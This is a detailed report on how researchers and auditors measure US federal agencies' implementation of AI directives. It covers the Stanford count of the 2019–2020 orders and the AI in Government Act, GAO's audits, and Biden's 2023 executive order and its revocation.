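# Measuring whether governments carry out the AI directives they issue

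## Directives, requirements and the bodies that check them

Governments increasingly give their own agencies formal instructions to write rules for using artificial intelligence, hire people who understand it, and test powerful models. A directive is any such instruction, whether issued as a statute, a presidential order, a budget-office memorandum or an action plan. Research on implementation compares the text of a directive with the record of what agencies then did. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, treat that comparison as a test of state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its own decisions. People who argue about how strictly to regulate AI tend to take this ability for granted. Agencies that cannot publish a list of their own AI systems on time seem less likely to be able to supervise the companies building the most advanced ones.

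### Kinds of directive

Most of the line-by-line evidence comes from the United States, where directives differ in whom they bind and how long they last. A statute is the most durable, since only a later law can change it, and it can bind companies and citizens as well as agencies. An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to officials. Richards explains in *Executive Orders* (2021), a Congressional Research Service primer, that an order has the force of law if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. It stays in effect after the president who signed it leaves office, but a successor can revoke it at once by signing another order, without consulting anyone. Richards gives the example of an order about a notice on union membership that federal contractors had to post. The first President Bush issued it in 1992,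 Clinton revoked it in 1993, the second President Bush restored it in 2001 and Obama revoked it again in 2009. President Biden's main order on AI lasted just under fifteen months. Congress can protect an order by writing its terms into law, or severely weaken it by refusing to fund it.

An order also cannot exceed the president's authority. TechTarget's *How CIOs are responding to AI oversight uncertainty* notes that the December 2025 order against state AI laws did not remove those laws. Standard clauses weaken orders further. Under Executive Order 14179 of January 2025 (reprinted by CustomsMobile), implementation is "subject to the availability of appropriations", and the order is not intended to create any rights. An agency without funds therefore has a lawful excuse for not acting, and an outsider who notices a missed deadline cannot rely on the order itself to force the work.

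The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget, issues binding instructions to agencies in numbered memoranda. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), numbered M-25-21, now governs agencies' use of AI. It applies to all executive departments and agencies, including the independent regulators that an earlier executive order had exempted, and it replaced a memorandum barely a year old. Memoranda can be withdrawn even faster than executive orders. OMB's *Rescission of M-25-13* (2025) cancels a memorandum about federal grants in one sentence and refers questions to agency lawyers in another. M-25-21 is harder to withdraw because the AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue it. The act also calls for updates every two years until 2037, so a future director may rewrite the guidance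 but may not lawfully abandon it.

An action plan is weaker still. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, says America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains "recommended policy actions". GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) bases its list of what agencies must do on 14 laws, orders and guidance documents, and the plan is not among them. Items in a plan gain legal force only when a law, an order or a memorandum adopts them. A voluntary accord between a government and companies has no legal force, and any party can leave it. One directive may combine these types. According to the business site Rework, the executive order of June 2026 included both a voluntary arrangement for access to frontier models, those at or near the most capable level of their time, and tasks that agencies had to finish in 30 or 60 days.

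### From a text to a list of requirements

A directive is too large to mark as done or not done, so researchers split it into requirements, each a single action that the text assigns to a named body. Lawrence and colleagues searched the three texts they studied for every instruction such as "shall publish", "shall review" or "shall consider". An implementation tracker lists the requirements, with the status of each and the evidence for that status.

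For example, suppose an order says, "The Secretary of Transportation shall issue guidance on using AI in bridge inspections within 90 days, shall train inspectors to follow it, and shall review the guidance every year." This sentence contains three requirements.

| Duty | Timing | What would show it done |
|---|---|---|
| Issue the guidance | Dated: 90 days after signature | The published guidance and its date |
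| Train the inspectors | No date | Training records, or an audit of them |
| Review the guidance | Continuing, every year | A new review each year |

If the guidance appears on day 80 and nothing else happens, a tracker that splits the sentence into three requirements shows one done. A tracker that treats the sentence as a single requirement would have to record a failure or, if the reader is lenient, a success. Such choices affect real counts. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), found 150 requirements in Biden's order, while GAO counts "over 100". A completion rate therefore means little without the list of requirements behind it, and rates based on different lists are not directly comparable.

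Lawrence and colleagues sort requirements by their timing. A time-boxed requirement has a specified date. An open-ended one calls for a definite action but sets no date. An ongoing one has neither a deadline nor a specific product, as when agencies must "prioritize" a policy goal. In its later tracker, Stanford HAI also counts regular duties, such as annual ones, as "ongoing". It is usually easy to tell whether an agency met a dated requirement. The other types often required interpretation, and Lawrence and colleagues resolved ambiguity in the agencies' favor. For an annual duty, it is cleaner to count each year as a separate requirement with its own date, because otherwise one early report can make a lapsed duty look fulfilled.

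In earlier research, Stanford HAI found a considerably higher completion rate for requirements with deadlines than for those without. Deadlines may make agencies act, but requirements with deadlines also tend to name a product that outsiders can look for. Stanford HAI notes that the difference may reflect what the public can verify.

Requirements also depend on one another. M-25-21 required the larger agencies to develop an AI strategy within 180 days, using a template from OMB, and to publish it. GAO lists OMB's duty to supply that template as having no due date, so an agency could miss its deadline while waiting for the template. Requirements vary in size, too. Appointing an official and founding a national research program each count as one requirement, which is why Stanford HAI warns against reading too much into raw totals.

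### What "carried out" can mean

In the bridge example, "carried out" might mean only that the department posted its guidance. It might also mean that the department did what the order and guidance call for and inspectors received their training, that inspectors now work differently on actual bridges, or that they miss fewer cracks, as intended. Each of these can happen or fail to happen largely independently of the paperwork. A 2019 order required agencies to publish plans for regulating AI. The Department of Energy posted a plan with "None" in every section, and Lawrence and colleagues counted it among the published plans.

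Trackers mostly measure publication because documents leave a public record. *Between Niti and Nyaya*, a 2026 paper on AI governance, finds that studies of implementation, including work by Lawrence and colleagues, have largely examined one kind of output or one stage of the process.

  

Stanford HAI's tracker sometimes includes evidence of an action and not just of a document. For example, the launch of a pilot program that gives researchers access to computing power was verified using the program's website and statements by partners outside government. Showing that a directive had an effect is harder, because a researcher would have to estimate what would have happened without the directive, and a list of completed tasks doesn't provide that estimate.

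### Who checks, and what they can see

The government knows the most about whether it has carried out its directives, and its fact sheets can cover work that no outsider could discover. But officials choose what goes into them and have an interest in reporting success. The claimed completion rate is the share of requirements that a government reports as complete.

Academic trackers compare such claims with public evidence. Stanford HAI's spreadsheet on Biden's order has separate columns for each requirement's status according to the White House, the responsible agency, and evidence that outsiders can check. The duty to make developers of powerful models report to the government is listed as "implemented" according to the White House but "in progress" according to the outside evidence. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) counts a requirement as implemented only if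 there is sufficient public evidence apart from the White House fact sheet. It classes partial or ambiguous progress as "in progress" and a claim without conclusive evidence as "not verifiably implemented".

Academics can cover a whole directive quickly, across dozens of agencies, but they see only what is public. How much that matters depends on the requirement. When an agency had to publish a document, Lawrence and colleagues checked the prescribed web address, a general web search, the agency's own site and the government's AI library. If all four fail, the agency has very probably not complied, or has made the document so hard to find that publishing it served little purpose. If an agency had to assess a risk or consider a policy, outsiders can infer little from the lack of a public record. Some nondisclosure is also justified. Stanford HAI accepts that publishing assessments of AI risks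 to critical infrastructure could endanger national security.

GAO has a legal right to agency records. Under the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, agencies must give the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, the information the office requires. If an agency withholds a record, the Comptroller General can demand it in writing, report the refusal to Congress after 20 days, and sue after 20 more. There are exceptions for foreign intelligence and for records that other statutes protect. The president or the director of OMB can also block a suit by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations. OMB has 15 of the AI requirements on GAO's list, so its director has some say over the scrutiny of OMB's own work. Officials can also decline to meet GAO's auditors, as those at OMB and the White House science office did during the 2025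 review, though the science office sent written comments. The review took about ten months, which is slow when a directive may last little more than a year.

Inspectors general are independent auditors and investigators, each attached to a federal body. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* counts 70 of them as of July 2026. They have direct access to their agency's records, can subpoena documents and can question people under oath. Agency heads generally cannot stop an audit, except in some cases on national security grounds. Inspectors general are therefore well placed to find out whether staff follow a written policy. Each usually examines only its own agency, so the inspector general for Homeland Security does not examine the same practice at another department. Their independence is also limited because the president or the agency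 head can remove them, in most cases after giving Congress 30 days' notice and reasons.

Outside the United States, national audit offices do work comparable to GAO's for their own parliaments. Journalists have no special right to records, but they can talk to officials who would not speak on the record to an auditor, and they can publish within days. Stanford HAI accepts media reports as evidence for its tracker.

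### Completion rates and lag

Let N be the number of requirements that have come due, I the number that outsiders can show to be done, and U the number of unverifiable requirements, those that public evidence shows neither as done nor as not done. The verified completion rate is I/N. If the evidence for the other requirements is correct, the true rate lies between two bounds:

I/N ≤ true completion rate ≤ (I + U)/N

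The lower bound assumes that agencies did none of the unverifiable work, and the upper bound that they did all of it. Suppose 20 requirements are due, and outsiders can confirm that nine are done and five are not, but cannot verify the other six. The verified rate is 45%, and the true rate is between 45% and 75%. A government that claims 70% may be right, but one that claims 90%, or 18 requirements, must be wrong about at least three of them, because no more than 15 can have been done.

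The gap between the bounds is U/N, and it can be wide. In the audit by Lawrence and colleagues, 26 of 45 requirements were unverifiable, a gap of 58 percentage points. When the gap is that wide, a low verified rate partly reflects secrecy or poor record-keeping, and not all of it can be read as inaction.

The reported implementation rate depends on whether work in progress counts and which requirements are in the denominator. For the same 21 requirements, Stanford HAI reported 52% as fully implemented and 90% as either implemented or in progress. Only the lower figure is a completion rate. GAO's list of 94 requirements would be a poor denominator because GAO kept only those with ongoing or forthcoming deliverables, which excluded many finished tasks.

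Lag is the time from a requirement's deadline to its completion. OMB issued its memorandum on regulating AI in November 2020, a lag of about 16 months. The publication date is often the only one available, and it overstates the lag when an agency finished the work earlier.

A more serious error is to average the lag of finished requirements alone. Suppose four requirements share a deadline, and agencies finish one on time and one two months late, while two are still unfinished 24 months after it. The finished pair has an average lag of one month, which makes the government look punctual, but the average for all four will be at least 12.5 months. Leaving out unfinished work removes the worst delays, so an agency's average looks better the more tasks it abandons.

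A safer measure is the share of all due requirements that are complete at fixed intervals after the deadline. In this case, it is 25% on the day of the deadline, 50% after two months and still 50% after 24 months. This measure also works when a president revokes an order. The unfinished requirements lapse, and a tracker can record them as incomplete up to that day without guessing whether the agencies would have finished them.

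## The 2019 and 2020 orders and the AI in Government Act

Lawrence and colleagues audited three directives from President Trump's first term, in the first systematic check of how far agencies had carried them out. GAO later examined many of the same duties using agency documents and interviews, so for some items we can find out what a search of public evidence missed.

### What the directives required

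Executive Order 13859, signed in February 2019, aimed to keep the United States ahead in AI. Agencies that do AI research had to give it priority in their budgets, make data and computing power easier for outside researchers to use, and support training. The Commerce Department had to plan how the government would take part in setting technical standards. OMB had 180 days to issue a memorandum on regulating AI outside government. Agencies with regulatory powers then had another 180 days to publish plans listing the laws that let them regulate AI, the information they collected about it from the organizations they regulate, and the new rules they were considering.

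Executive Order 13960, signed in December 2020, set nine principles for the government's own AI systems, including that they should be lawful, safe and understandable. Every year, agencies had to inventory their uses of AI, publish the inventory, and correct or retire any system that conflicted with the principles. The order exempted the military, the intelligence agencies and independent regulators. OMB had to publish a roadmap of the guidance it planned to write. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring rules for the civil service, had to list the government's staff rotation programs and report on how they could bring more AI expertise into agencies.

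The AI in Government Act became law the same month. It required the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing and property for other agencies, to run a center of AI expertise. OMB had to issue guidance on how agencies should buy and use AI, and agencies had to publish plans for following it. OPM had to create or update an official job category for AI work and forecast how many employees in that category each agency would need.

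### The Stanford count

The researchers searched public sources from late October to November 23, 2022. They published the results that December in Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, a white paper they later turned into the 2023 conference paper.

Most of the researchers' coding rules favored the agencies. They counted late work as implemented, and they counted a duty with no deadline as implemented if public information strongly suggested that agencies were performing it. If a duty did not require a public report and they found no public information about it, they usually recorded it as "not known", assuming that officials were at least making a good-faith effort. They were stricter about requirements with deadlines, which they could mark as not implemented if they found no public sign of completion.

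| Directive | Implemented | Not known | Not implemented | Verified rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 13859 (2019) | 9 | 13 | 1 | 39% |
| Order 13960 (2020) | 2 | 12 | 2 | 13% |
| AI in Government Act (2020) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 17% |
| Total | 12 | 26 | 7 | 27% |

These counts come from the detailed tables in the paper's appendix. The main text gives 11 of 45 requirements as implemented, "or roughly 27 percent", but 11 of 45 is 24%, and 11, 26 and 7 add up to 44. The correct number of implemented requirements is 12. The paper's summary table also swaps the headings "implemented" and "not implemented", so the 67% of the act that agencies had not carried out appears as implemented.

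The true completion rate was therefore between 12/45, or 27%, and (12 + 26)/45, or 84%. Lawrence and colleagues summarized this as "fewer than 40 percent" verified, which is correct but imprecise. They had marked only seven requirements, or 16%, as not implemented.

The act's only success was the center at GSA, which had opened in 2019, more than a year before Congress required it. Nearly two years after the act passed, the researchers could not verify that it had led to anything new.

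Deadlines seem to have made little difference to completion. In the two orders, the researchers could verify 7 of the 22 dated requirements that had come due (32%) and 4 of the 17 undated ones (24%). With the act included, the rates are 27% and 26%. Deadlines did make failures easier to see. All seven requirements listed as "not implemented" were dated, and 46% of dated requirements were listed as "not known", compared with 74% of undated ones.

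### Plans for regulating AI

By November 2022, 18 months after the deadline, Lawrence and colleagues could find plans for regulating AI from only five of 41 agencies, or 12%. The five were the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services (HHS), and Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the US Agency for International Development (USAID). HHS listed 11 statutes that gave it power over AI, 10 barriers to using the technology, and four regulatory actions it was planning. Only Energy's plan had "None" in every section. They found no plan from the Department of Transportation, which oversees aviation and car safety, or from the Department of Homeland Security.

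The figure of 41 was an estimate. The order applied to "implementing agencies" with regulatory powers and let the leaders of a White House committee on AI decide which agencies those were. The committee never published a list, and one of its members did not answer when the researchers asked. The researchers counted the cabinet-level bodies with rulemaking powers, 19 independent regulators and USAID.

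The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) told GAO that the order covered every agency with a seat on the committee, which included 14 of the 23 agencies in the audit. OSTP had no record of telling the agencies this. One agency thought it was "likely" covered, and two did not know. OSTP objected that the order did not require it to notify anyone. GAO replied that agencies could not be expected to know their status if nobody told them.

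EPA and USAID were not on the list of 14, so two of the five published plans came from agencies that apparently had no duty to write one. Energy, Veterans Affairs, EPA and USAID told GAO that they had no regulatory authority over AI. Energy's answer of "None" may therefore have been accurate about its powers, although the form also asked about other things.

The completion rate is low whichever list of agencies is used. By November 2022, three of the 14 agencies on OSTP's list had posted a plan (21%). Of the six agencies that told GAO they were covered and had regulatory powers, only HHS had posted one (17%).

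### Inventories of AI systems

The share of agencies that published an inventory depends heavily on which agencies are counted. The order covered agencies in general, and Lawrence and colleagues identified 220 bodies that might be subject to it. They repeated the count for bodies with more than 400 employees, and again for those where an earlier study had found AI in use or under consideration by 2019. They did each count twice, once treating every body separately and once grouping it with its parent, so that the Federal Aviation Administration, for example, counted as part of the Department of Transportation. The table gives the number with a published inventory.

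| Group | Bodies counted separately | Grouped under parents |
|---|---|---|
| All that might be covered | 52 of 220 (24%) | 17 of 78 (22%) |
| More than 400 employees | 47 of 125 (38%) | 16 of 37 (43%) |
| Known AI use | 26 of 49 (53%) | 12 of 23 (52%) |

Of 22 major agencies required by law to have a chief financial officer, 17 (77%) had posted an inventory or a statement that they had no AI to report. Critics and defenders of the government's record could therefore cite different figures, 24% and 77%, from the same search.

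The 24% is a poor measure of compliance. Many small bodies may have had no AI, and neither the order nor the official guidance made clear whether they had to say so. About half of the agencies with known AI use had disclosed nothing. This is more informative because those agencies probably had something to disclose, though some of the earlier examples were only plans, and agencies may have dropped others by 2022.

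Published inventories could also be incomplete. The Homeland Security inventory omitted the system that Customs and Border Protection uses to match travelers' faces, even though that system has its own public website and six published privacy assessments. The Department of Energy listed 45 uses from three of its offices, but a different office in the department had advertised more than 60 AI projects in 2020.

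GAO could see the lists that agencies had sent to OMB as well as the public ones. Twenty of the 23 agencies it reviewed had reported 1,241 current and planned uses, and 353 of these were not public. The researchers had found 49 uses in Commerce's public inventory, while GAO counted 285 in the department's submission for fiscal year 2022. The gap is partly due to Commerce having included duplicates and research projects that did not belong on the list.

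Such errors were common. Only five of the 20 agencies gave complete information for every use. The lists contained 277 research projects that the rules excluded, and 346 entries omitted the system's stage of development. The State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI.

By September 2023, GAO found that 18 of the 23 agencies had public inventories and that the requirement did not apply to the other five. This was a clear improvement on the previous autumn. Several agencies, including Education, Treasury and OPM, had posted an inventory or an explanation after the Stanford white paper came out. The paper may have prompted some of them, though Lawrence and colleagues do not claim to have shown this. They also warn that the measure will no longer be a good guide to how well prepared agencies are if agencies start working toward it.

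### What GAO's access added

Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge that the Stanford count may underestimate implementation, because agencies may have acted without telling the public, especially where a duty did not call for a published document.

GAO's audit makes it possible to test the objection on some items. From April 2022 to December 2023, the auditors compared agencies' documents with 18 requirements from the same directives and interviewed officials. If an agency could not produce evidence, GAO rated the requirement as not implemented. Inferring this from missing evidence is fairer for an auditor than for an outsider, because an agency that has the document can give it to the auditor.

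GAO's findings change four entries in the Stanford count:

- OPM had sent Congress its plan for the AI job category in December 2021, so one "not implemented" requirement had in fact been met.
- OPM had neither listed the staff rotation programs nor written the report on them by September 2023. Both were "not known" in the Stanford count, and both become failures.
- Eight major agencies had no plan for bringing their AI systems into line with the 2020 order. This requirement also moves from "not known" to "not implemented", under the same approach that the researchers took to inventories, where widespread non-compliance counted as failure.

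The totals become 13 implemented, 23 not known and 9 not implemented:

13/45 = 29% ≤ true completion rate ≤ (13 + 23)/45 = 80%

The range narrowed only slightly, mainly because GAO did not test most of the unknown items. Both ends moved because agencies had done a little more than the public could verify, but had not done some things that the public could not rule out their having done.

GAO found compliance with two other requirements that the researchers had left as "not known". All 23 agencies had named an official responsible for AI, and all 20 that reported using AI had prepared an inventory. These findings do not settle whether either requirement was met across the government, because the order covered many more agencies than GAO examined. Although failures at a few large agencies are enough to show that a government-wide duty went unmet, compliance at the largest agencies is only weak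 evidence that the rest complied.

GAO had access to agencies, but an auditor who relies on an agency's own account of its AI use can miss things that an outsider finds with a web search. GAO reported that ten of the 23 agencies had met every requirement that applied to them. Two of the ten, the Department of Housing and Urban Development and the Small Business Administration, had told GAO that they had no AI uses. Lawrence and colleagues had counted both as non-compliant because they found strong public evidence of AI at each, including press coverage of an AI tool for detecting fraud in housing grants.

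GAO's audit also took much longer than the Stanford search, at 20 months compared with about one month. By the time GAO published, President Biden had signed a new AI order that replaced some of the duties under review.

### What became of the overdue items

GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including 15 that an agency correct its inventory. By August 2024, GAO had closed four of the 35, or 11%. It closed one because Biden's order contained the overdue roadmap that the 2020 order had required from OMB. It closed two more because of a single OPM memorandum on rotation programs, and the fourth because of the Department of Transportation's regulatory plan.

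GAO made recommendations only where it had found a failing, so this 11% is not a completion rate for the directives. An agency with an open recommendation may also have done some of the work. Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs submitted new inventories, but GAO found gaps in them. EPA said it had updated its inventory but did not provide a copy. Several other agencies had set target dates in late 2024 or early 2025.

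The later record for the seven requirements that the Stanford count had as not implemented is mixed.

| Requirement | Later record |
|---|---|
| Agencies' plans for regulating AI | Two of the six agencies that said they were covered had plans by September 2023; Transportation followed in April 2024 |
| OMB's roadmap of future guidance | Biden's order of October 2023 served as the roadmap |
| Public inventories of AI uses | Major agencies had complied by September 2023, though most lists had errors |
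| OMB's guidance on buying and using AI | Still missing in November 2023; mostly complete by May 2024 |
| Agencies' plans for following that guidance | On hold in 2023 because there was no guidance to follow |
| OPM's plan for an AI job category | Sent to Congress in December 2021, about seven months late |
| The job category and staffing forecasts | Forecasts done by May 2024; no new or updated category |

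OMB was responsible for the two delays that held up other agencies. Its memorandum on regulating AI was due in August 2019 but came out on November 17, 2020. Lawrence and colleagues put the lag at about 16 months, but the dates they report are 15 months apart. Agencies had 180 days from the memorandum to write their plans, so OMB's delay moved their deadline from about February 2020 to May 2021. The Department of Transportation submitted its plan 35 months after the May 2021 deadline, and more than four years after the original one.

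OMB's guidance on agencies' own use of AI took even longer. GAO gives the deadline as September 23, 2021, while Lawrence and colleagues put it in October. OMB issued a draft in November 2023, after Biden's order had called for similar guidance, and the final memorandum, M-24-10, was out by May 2024. The guidance was therefore between 26 and 32 months late. GAO found that even then OMB had not supplied a template for agencies' plans, which the act also required.

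OMB could evidently act faster on some instructions. GAO found that by June 2024, less than eight months after Biden issued his order, OMB and other agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the management and staffing requirements GAO selected from it. The AI in Government Act was then three and a half years old.

OMB's missing guidance accounts for two of the seven failures in the Stanford count, one for OMB and one for the agencies that could not write plans without it. GAO held only OMB responsible and rated the agencies' plans "pending". Since one office's inaction can produce several missed requirements, a low completion rate does not necessarily mean that many offices failed.

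### Why so much was left undone

Lawrence and colleagues attribute the results mainly to weak state capacity. In their view, agencies lacked technical experts, staff and committed leaders, and vague instructions added to the problem. They cite an estimate that fewer than 2% of new PhD graduates in machine learning went into government in 2020, while 60% went into industry.

The evidence that the instructions were vague is strong. Agencies did not know whether they had to write regulatory plans, and the broad definition of AI left them wide discretion over what to list.

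The evidence that agencies lacked resources is weaker. Four agencies explained to GAO why they had no regulatory plan, and only Interior cited limited resources. Agriculture said its AI work was mostly internal research, Homeland Security had set up a working group, and other agencies were reviewing Transportation's plan. OPM mentioned competing priorities, but it also thought a single job category was the wrong approach because AI work is spread across many occupations. OPM's objection looks more like disagreement with Congress than inability to comply.

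Lawrence and colleagues do not rule out other explanations. Officials may have put less effort into the 2020 order because the president who signed it was about to leave office. Agencies may also comply more readily when it helps them. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration listed 36 AI uses, which may have helped it make the case for more funding. There is also little comparable research on directives outside AI, so the study cannot show whether agencies handled these three worse than directives in general.

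The researchers recommend that directives state which agencies must comply, which AI systems count, and what it means if an agency does not respond. They also recommend that Congress pay for technical expertise if agencies fall short because they lack capacity. Finally, they want senior officials in the White House and the agencies to take charge of the work and use it to plan, instead of treating each requirement as a formality.

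Clearer instructions would probably be the easiest of these to provide. GAO recommended an even simpler step, that OSTP list the agencies that had to write regulatory plans. OSTP disagreed, and the recommendation was still open in July 2024, more than five years after the order.

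## Biden's 2023 executive order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, lacked several of the faults that Lawrence and colleagues had found in earlier directives. Most tasks had a named official in charge and a date. Stanford HAI divided the order into 150 requirements and found that 108 (72%) had a deadline. More than 50 bodies led at least one requirement, with White House offices leading 25 and the Department of Commerce 24. But 13 requirements fell to all agencies or to a loosely defined group, such as agencies that fund life-sciences research.

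According to GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024), the deadlines ran from 30 to 540 days after the order. About 94% fell within the first year and nearly a fifth within the first 90 days, so outsiders could check the work in stages. Stanford HAI suggested that the administration might be hurrying because a new president could revoke the order. The share of requirements with a deadline varied by subject, from 90% in the section on safety to 50% in the sections on workers and privacy. A completion rate for dated requirements therefore covers a larger share of the safety requirements than of the privacy requirements.

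### How the tracker judged a requirement

Three requirements that the White House listed as complete show how the Stanford researchers used the tracker's categories.

The Treasury had to publish a report by March 28, 2024, on how financial institutions should manage cybersecurity risks from AI. It did so on March 27, and researchers at Stanford HAI marked the requirement "implemented". The Department of Homeland Security had to publish data on how AI experts had used the immigration system, and a guide in several languages to their options for working in the United States. The researchers found both documents but no way to change the language of the guide, so they marked this requirement "in progress". The Department of Labor had to report to the president on how well agencies could support workers who lose their jobs to AI. The White House said the department had submitted the report, but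 the researchers found no other sign of it and marked the requirement "not verifiably implemented".

The 2022 count had a category for requirements that agencies had not implemented, but this tracker has none. An instruction that an agency ignored and one that it followed privately could both be labeled "not verifiably implemented". The "in progress" label also combines different cases, because it includes continuing duties that an agency may be performing as required.

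Some of the judgments were strict. The Department of Defense had 120 days to sign a contract with the National Academies, which advise the government on science, for a study of AI and biological risks. The White House counted the signed contract as completion. The researchers marked the requirement "in progress" because the Academies were still forming the study committee, although the deadline arguably applied only to the contract. Other judgments were generous. The tracker lists the Department of Energy's duty to develop tools for building scientific AI models as "implemented", next to a note that describes the work as in progress.

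### Official claims and outside checks

The White House (2024) reported in January 2024 that agencies had finished all the 90-day actions, and at each later milestone it again reported that they had finished everything due.

| Milestone | White House claim | Stanford HAI's count |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days (January 2024) | All complete | 11 of 21 implemented (52%), 8 in progress, 2 not verifiable |
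| 180 days (April 2024) | All complete, on schedule | 49 of 69 implemented (71%) |
| 270 days (July 2024) | All complete, on schedule | None |
| One year (October 2024) | "More than one hundred" complete, on schedule | None |

Stanford HAI's first analysis, in February 2024, led with a success rate of 90%, which counted the 8 requirements in progress as well as the 11 implemented. Its later summary page, *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, gives only the 52% that were implemented. Supporters and critics of the order could each quote Stanford accurately, but only the 52% is comparable with the White House's claim that agencies had finished the work.

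The January fact sheet listed 29 actions, which Stanford HAI matched to 31 requirements. Ten of these requirements were not yet due. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that agencies had finished three actions early and that seven had no deadline. Stanford HAI could confirm four of these ten, which lowers the verified rate for the whole fact sheet to 15 of 31, or 48%. It also found early work on eight requirements that the fact sheet left out.

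Another 48 requirements came due in the next 90 days, bringing the total to 69. In April the White House said that agencies had completed all the 180-day actions, but it did not describe every one. The order required the State Department to create a program to attract AI talent from overseas. At the end of May, the researchers still had found no specific White House statement about this requirement and no evidence of such a program from other sources.

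The tracker probably also missed some completed work. It records no evidence that Homeland Security had reviewed and clarified the immigration routes open to AI experts, but under a different requirement it quotes a department web page that describes changes to those routes.

Agencies missed at least two of the order's deadlines, contrary to the claim that they did everything on schedule. The Department of Labor had until December 14, 2023, to ask the public which occupations were short of workers, but it posted the request on December 15. The General Services Administration had until January 2024 to issue a framework for prioritizing AI products in the government's security review of cloud services, but GAO found that the final version came out on June 27, about five months late.

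*Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), the White House's fact sheet for the order's first anniversary, reported "more than one hundred" actions over the year. Stanford's figures imply that about 101 requirements were due by then, so this was another claim of 100% completion. Stanford HAI last updated the statuses in June 2024, before most of the final 30 or so requirements came due. The 71% is therefore the last broad outside measurement of the order's implementation, and it covers less than half of the 150 requirements.

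### Secrecy and its limits

Agencies had good reason not to publish some of their work. Those responsible for critical infrastructure, such as the electric grid, had to assess how AI might endanger it and send their findings to Homeland Security. The White House said nine agencies had done so, but Homeland Security did not release the details. Stanford HAI accepts that even naming the agencies that had not finished could reveal where the country was unprepared.

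The Department of Commerce also said little about the reports it required from developers of the most powerful models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the requirement applied mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers had to describe their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of safety tests. Publishing these details could help thieves and competitors. Commerce also did not name the companies that had to report, which is harder to justify because a list would have given outsiders something to check.

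Agencies can often prove that a sensitive document exists without publishing all of it. The Department of Homeland Security sent the president a report on whether AI could help people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then released selected findings. Stanford HAI accepted the release as proof of completion. It also accepted the Department of Energy's published summary of the risks and benefits of AI for energy infrastructure as proof that the department had done its share of the infrastructure assessments.

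Security does not explain the gaps in transport and health. According to the January fact sheet, the Department of Transportation had set up a working group of executives and asked several advisory bodies how to use AI safely. The researchers found no specifics about either step in any other source. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had to create an AI task force, and an official said in oral testimony to Congress that it had. The researchers eventually marked this as implemented, partly because of their own contacts with the department, though HHS had still not formally announced the task force's members.

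In April 2024 the White House added that HHS had developed a strategy for AI in health care. The researchers found only a request for information from one division of the department. HHS had until late October to produce the strategy, so it had not missed a deadline, but the White House had taken credit for the strategy six months before the deadline with nothing public to support the claim.

Duties to "consider" something are hard to verify even when nothing is secret. For example, the State Department had to consider updating a list of skills that affects how soon some exchange visitors can return to work in the United States. It could have complied fully and still decided not to update the list.

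### GAO's review

GAO reviewed the order from January to September 2024 and rated all 13 of the requirements it examined as fully implemented. The review covered managing AI in government, hiring AI staff and coordinating the order. Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, told MeriTalk that the review was "a good news report" and that GAO had no recommendations to make, which is rare.

GAO's finding that agencies met all 13 requirements doesn't contradict Stanford's 71%, because GAO chose requirements that agencies were likely to have met. All 13 mattered across the government, had clear deliverables, and were either due by the end of March 2024 or already in effect. They made up less than a tenth of the 150, and none concerned the safety of companies' models.

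GAO's standard of proof was also fairly forgiving:

- A board that funds technology upgrades had to consider giving priority to AI projects. GAO accepted officials' account that the board had done so verbally at two meetings in November 2023.
- OMB had to issue instructions for agencies' inventories of their AI systems. GAO gave it credit for instructions from early 2023, months before Biden signed the order, and for a draft update that OMB expected to finalize by the end of 2024.
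- The General Services Administration got the top rating for its framework despite the five-month delay.

One of the substantial items was OMB's memorandum on agencies' own use of AI. It contained all nine elements the order called for and met the order's deadline, though it was long overdue under the AI in Government Act.

Pressure from the White House plausibly made agencies move faster than they had on earlier directives. GAO reports that a new White House AI Council met every four to six weeks, and that a task force on hiring met weekly at first. Agencies had to do the work on top of their other duties. "We didn't take things off their plate," Ben Buchanan, an official in the White House science office, told Axios. Agencies had hired more than 150 AI specialists by April 2024, which will have helped, but much of the work was due before most of them could have contributed. At least for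 guidance, committees and hiring rules, the earlier delays seem to have had as much to do with leadership as with a lack of staff.

### What survived the revocation

A year after the order was issued, Axios (2024) played down the threat of repeal because agencies would have implemented most of the order before a new president took office. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Axios that it would make no sense for the next president to start from scratch. President Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 (GAO) on January 20, 2025, his first day in office.

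The revocation immediately ended any duties that agencies had not yet completed. For example, the National Science Foundation had until April 2025 to set up four new AI research institutes, and the White House had reported two by October 2024. The revocation did not automatically undo completed work. Executive Order 14179, signed three days later, directed officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. The results varied widely, as five of the order's best-known products show.

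**Developers' reports.** By October 2024, according to the White House, companies had told Commerce about their safety tests, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. Commerce had proposed a rule in September to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order, which ended the duty to report. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets developers submit their most powerful models for government review up to 30 days before release. This review is voluntary, as Fortune (2026) notes, whereas Biden's order required developers to report information. That difference limits the resemblance between the two, though PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, says the new arrangement closely mirrors Biden's requirement.

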